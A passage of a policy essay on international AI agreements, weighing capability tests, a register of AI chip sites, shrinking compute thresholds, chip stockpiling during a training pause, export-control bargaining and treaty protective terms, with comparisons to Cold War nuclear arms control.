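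An agreement can limit false reassurance by making each passed test apply to only one version of a model for a fixed period. Evaluators should also have to list the dangers their tests could not rule out. Governments could agree that a failed test brings forward the talks on limits, and that no number of passes can postpone them. The main drawback is delay, because companies would have to repeat tests whenever they changed a model substantially, and few evaluators have the necessary skills and access.

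### A register of large computing sites

A register would list the sites that hold large groups of AI chips, and the type and number of chips at each. Nearly every limit on training would need one, so the register is the clearest case of institutional interdependence among the four measures.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and asked what inspectors would have to do. Inspectors would need to follow new chips from the factory, find existing undeclared chips, and check how monitored sites use their chips. They think following new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. They also think inspectors could control a monitored site by combining cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves, and by repeating some of the declared computations to see whether the results match.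 If inspectors were still unsure, they could have the power cut.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 such mechanisms and groups them into six layers. Each layer has a mechanism for every part of the task, so a government that distrusts the devices on a chip might rely on a different layer. Several of the methods still need research. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether they were technically possible, not the legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

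Finding undeclared chips is the hardest task, and this is the best reason to start a register early. Once inspectors track every new chip, the hidden stock can no longer grow, and they need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the sites of only about 15 percent, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

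A register could weaken a later limit if governments treated it as a complete count. It could also make them less willing to accept more inspection, because a list of sites used to check compliance also helps an enemy choose targets. Daley adds that a series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could analyse stored reports later with better AI. He wants monitoring systems to pass on only what is needed to judge compliance, and the inspected country to be able to check what those systems collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state.

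Governments could reduce the danger by declaring national totals first and exact sites later, with strict rules on how long the inspectorate may keep the data. But this leaves more doubt about compliance in the meantime, and Daley expects opponents of an agreement to use that doubt to demand more access.

The register also has to stay up to date. The draft treaty would require a new version every 90 days and at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, so that inspectors could watch the transfer. The most important term may be the minimum size at which a site must be registered, because a register that covers only today's largest sites will be little use if a later limit applies to much smaller ones.

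### How long does a fixed compute threshold last?

Governments have already written compute thresholds into law, but these laws impose duties on developers rather than ban large training runs. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

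Suppose an international agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a permitted run can achieve what would have taken *g*ᵗ times as many operations at the start. To hold ability at the original level, governments would have to divide the limit by *g*ᵗ.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Worth of a permitted run after two years | Limit that would hold ability level | H100 chips needed to reach that limit in 100 days |
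|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 time | 10²⁶ | About 23,000 |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 2,600 |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 650 |
| 50 times | 2,500 times | 4 × 10²² | About 9 |

The last column assumes, as before, that the chips run at half their rated speed.

The rate of three times a year is close to a historical estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites earlier research that found a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, which is 2.5 to 3 times a year, depending on how one counts the period.

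The rate of six times a year comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined the results of many tests into one score for each model. To separate better methods from bigger training runs, it had to estimate the effect of extra computation alone on the score. Only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data for this. The estimated gain is about four times a year based on the Llama 2 models and about 20 times based on the Llama 3.1 models. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from no gain to 50 times a year, with six as a central figure.

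The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models to measure each one's contribution. Combining their results with estimates from other research, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times over the whole period for small amounts of computation, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Much of the larger gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation. If small runs improve more slowly than large ones, a low limit would remain effective for longer than the table suggests. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the values adjusted during training, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

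A limit on computation would probably not stop the search for better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computation past innovations had required and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. This is compatible with the results on small models, since researchers may discover a method with few chips even if it helps mainly in large runs. Scher and colleagues would restrict research and also set their limit well below the level they consider dangerous, to leave a margin for better methods.

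A fixed threshold could weaken a later limit in two ways. It could reassure people after it had stopped restraining the most capable models. It would also give a government that wanted looser rules a reason to delay talks, because the rules would loosen without any new agreement.

### Who should lower the threshold?

Both existing laws allow for change. The European Commission must amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In California, a state department reviews the definitions each year, but it can only advise the legislature, according to a State Assembly analysis.

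The draft treaty goes further by letting the head of its agency change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the agency's 15-member council approved it. This allows a quick response, but a government that expects to lose the vote may hesitate to join.

If the limit fell automatically each year unless the parties agreed otherwise, a government that wanted looser rules would have to bargain for them and could not get them by delaying. The right rate would be hard to choose. Suppose the schedule assumes that the value of a permitted run grows sixfold each year, but the true figure is 1.5. After two years the limit would be 16 times lower than it needed to be, and companies would have good grounds to complain. If the schedule assumes threefold growth and the true figure is six, a permitted run after two years would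 still be worth four times as much as at the start.

A lower limit is also harder to enforce, because satellites reliably detect only sites with about 10,000 chips or more. Koopmanschap and Barten base that figure on one open study, in which a computer program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building, and even a large one might escape notice if a government tried hard to hide it. A run at the original limit of 10²⁶ would need about 23,000 chips for 100 days, which inspectors have a good chance of spotting. After two years of tightening, a prohibited run could need only 2,600 chips, or 650.

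Governments should therefore design the register for the lowest limit they expect to need, even if the first limit is much higher. They could also start with a modest automatic cut and make larger cuts if test results justify them. Both choices make the first agreement more expensive, because inspectors would have to visit many sites that could not yet break the rules.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

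A pause in training does not stop anyone from buying chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show how these purchases could undermine a pause even if everyone complied with it. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower then resumes work in secret.

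If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because most of its earlier progress came from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. By then the leader would have less than half as long to respond, even though the gap between the two countries' best models had not changed. A system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

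Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. If inspectors make *m* discoveries a month on average, they will catch a secret programme within *w* months with probability 1 − exp(−*mw*). Let *C* be what a country gains from cooperation, *T* what it gains from cheating successfully, and *R* what it gets from an open race. Cheating does not pay if

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w*

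In Gan's example, *C* is 2.5, *T* is 3.2 and *R* is 1. When the follower needs 12 months to catch up, monitoring that would find a secret programme after 31 months on average is enough to deter one. After two years of the pause, monitoring would have to find one after 15 months on average. But neither country would pay to find one in less than 18 months on average, so the agreement can last just under 19 months.

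The exact date means little, because Gan chose the values for illustration. Deterrence is also a weak standard, since a secret programme would still succeed 68 percent of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. The result also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, since in the model a follower that overtook the paused leader would still lose the longer race after the leader restarted. The more secure general point is that if computing power grows during a pause, there is less time to respond to cheating.

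The agreement in the example would last almost 32 months instead of 19 if monitoring cost half as much. It could last about 25 months if both countries did the same amount of safety research and inspectors verified it, which would make cooperation worth more. Preparing to restart also matters, because the agreement would last only 15 months if the leader needed a month to restart. Scheduling the restart earlier would leave less time for a secret programme to succeed.

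The most direct remedy is to limit new chips as well as training. This is expensive because companies also use those chips to run finished models for customers. A pause of a few months could probably work without a limit on chips, but a pause of several years would be hard to sustain if both sides kept doubling their computing power.

### Should export controls be traded for an early agreement?

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and could offer to relax the rules in return for a register or a threshold. China would gain a valuable concession early, and the United States would have less to offer for a stricter limit later. China could also end inspections in a day, while the United States could not recover chips already sold.

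More chips in China would also make a later pause harder to protect. In Gan's model, a follower with as much research capacity as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even if it learned nothing from the leader. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for that much at the original cost. The chips and the pause are therefore interdependent militarily as well as in bargaining.

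Export controls may still help less than their supporters think. In the model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, adds only 1.3 months to its catch-up time. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months, so better protection against theft might help more than tighter export rules. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* likewise finds that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips for that work.

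*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also raises the possibility that the United States might not need an agreement at all if strict export controls and very good security preserved its lead. A government that believes this will demand major concessions in return for relaxing the controls.

As a compromise, Washington could release chips in batches. Each batch would go to a registered site after inspectors had confirmed a further step, much as Iran received its frozen money in monthly instalments from 2014. Washington would keep most of its leverage, and the register would grow with the sales. But China might refuse to open its sites in exchange for a small first batch, and the offer would lose value if Chinese factories learned to make equally good chips.

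### The time needed to build inspection

An early measure can also delay a later one if governments sign it and then neglect the inspectorate. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty. AI governance cannot wait that long, so he proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or in each country separately. The tests would measure what a verification system detects, what secrets it leaks, and how quickly it gives a warning.

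Fast detection is especially important, because once a developer has copied the model produced by a banned training run, stopping the computers will not remove the danger. The designers of an inspection system therefore need to know how large a hidden run it must detect, and how soon.

Governments should settle those figures before they know which answer suits them. Otherwise opponents can keep raising the standard, as some opponents of a full nuclear test ban did. A large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, but those opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating and treated any remaining doubt as unacceptable. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, including how to count a training run split among several sites and when better methods have made a threshold obsolete.

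The draft treaty requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot yet monitor well enough, which gives owners a strong reason to help the inspectors. This would also be very disruptive in the first months, when few inspection methods would be ready and many of the affected chips would be serving hospitals, banks and other customers.

### What would the protective terms cost?

No single term protects against every danger, and some of them conflict.

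| Term | Danger it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | One side keeps an early gain and stops negotiating | Development may resume with many more chips |
| Automatic tightening | Better methods make a threshold meaningless | The schedule may be wrong, and smaller sites are harder to find |
| Reversible first step | One side is stuck with a concession after the other cheats | Either side can leave easily |
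| Reserved concession | Nothing remains to trade for a stricter limit | The first agreement is harder to reach, and the concession may lose value |
| Parallel talks | The first measure becomes the last | Few experts are available, and one dispute may spread to both sets of talks |

An expiry date is most useful for a measure that benefits one side more than the other, but it is riskier for a pause. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples during a one-year pause, enough to double the speed of research when it resumes. If the agreement expired before researchers had made AI much safer, the pause would have led to a faster race.

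The draft treaty takes the opposite approach. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing country would have to hand over its large groups of chips or permanently disable them. This removes the advantage of stockpiling chips and then leaving, but it requires a great deal of trust from a government joining for the first time, so it would suit a later stage better than an early one.

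A first agreement would probably be safer with a short term and conditions for renewal. For example, the parties could renew a pause only if inspectors had completed agreed trials and the register covered new chips. Each government could then leave without much loss if the other had not done its part. The parties would also need a plan for the additional chips at expiry, since returning to the old rules would not restore the old situation.

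Some AI measures are also harder to reverse than others. A company can restart a paused training run, but it cannot take back information that inspectors have learned, and a government cannot recall a model that others have copied. Two steps that look equally temporary may therefore leave one side with a permanent loss. Negotiators could begin by exchanging national chip totals and holding trials at sites with few secrets.

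Parallel talks have fewer drawbacks, and they help most with measures that provide little leverage, such as the incident channel. Diplomats could discuss declarations of training runs while engineers tested ways to check them. But the two governments should avoid making every small agreement depend on the main talks, because a dispute about export controls could then close the incident channel just when they needed it.

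### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In 1961 Kennedy could offer to scrap American bombers because his government owned them, but private companies develop the leading American AI models. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that these companies compete with one another and may give too little weight to national interests. A company can make a concession that its government might have wanted to trade, as when Anthropic admitted outside evaluators without asking for anything from China. If the concession is voluntary, the company can withdraw it just as easily. A law could bind the companies, but the government would then have to negotiate at home as well as abroad, much as Kennedy did with the Joint Chiefs over the test ban.

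AI also changes too fast for three-year stages like those in the American outline of 1962. If efficiency grew three to six times a year, a permitted training run at the end of a stage would achieve as much as one 27 to 216 times larger at the start. Negotiations could take that long too, so a limit might be out of date before it took effect.

There is also no agreed unit to count. Cold War negotiators argued about launchers and warheads, but both sides could define a missile. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban large training runs, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. MIRI's draft treaty has a separate, lower limit for further training of a finished model. Even these rules would miss some progress, because newer models can gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without new training.

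Test scores are not a simple unit either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a single score, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than their scores predicted on a programming test, and Google's Gemini models did so on a test that used images. Two countries whose models have the same score could therefore have quite different strengths, so AI has no obvious equivalent of the equal 30 percent cuts in the American outline.

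Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that neither could escape retaliation. Daley warns that an AI race might lack that basis for restraint if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly. A government that expected to win such a race would have little reason to accept an early measure that gave its rival time to catch up, whatever protective terms came with it.
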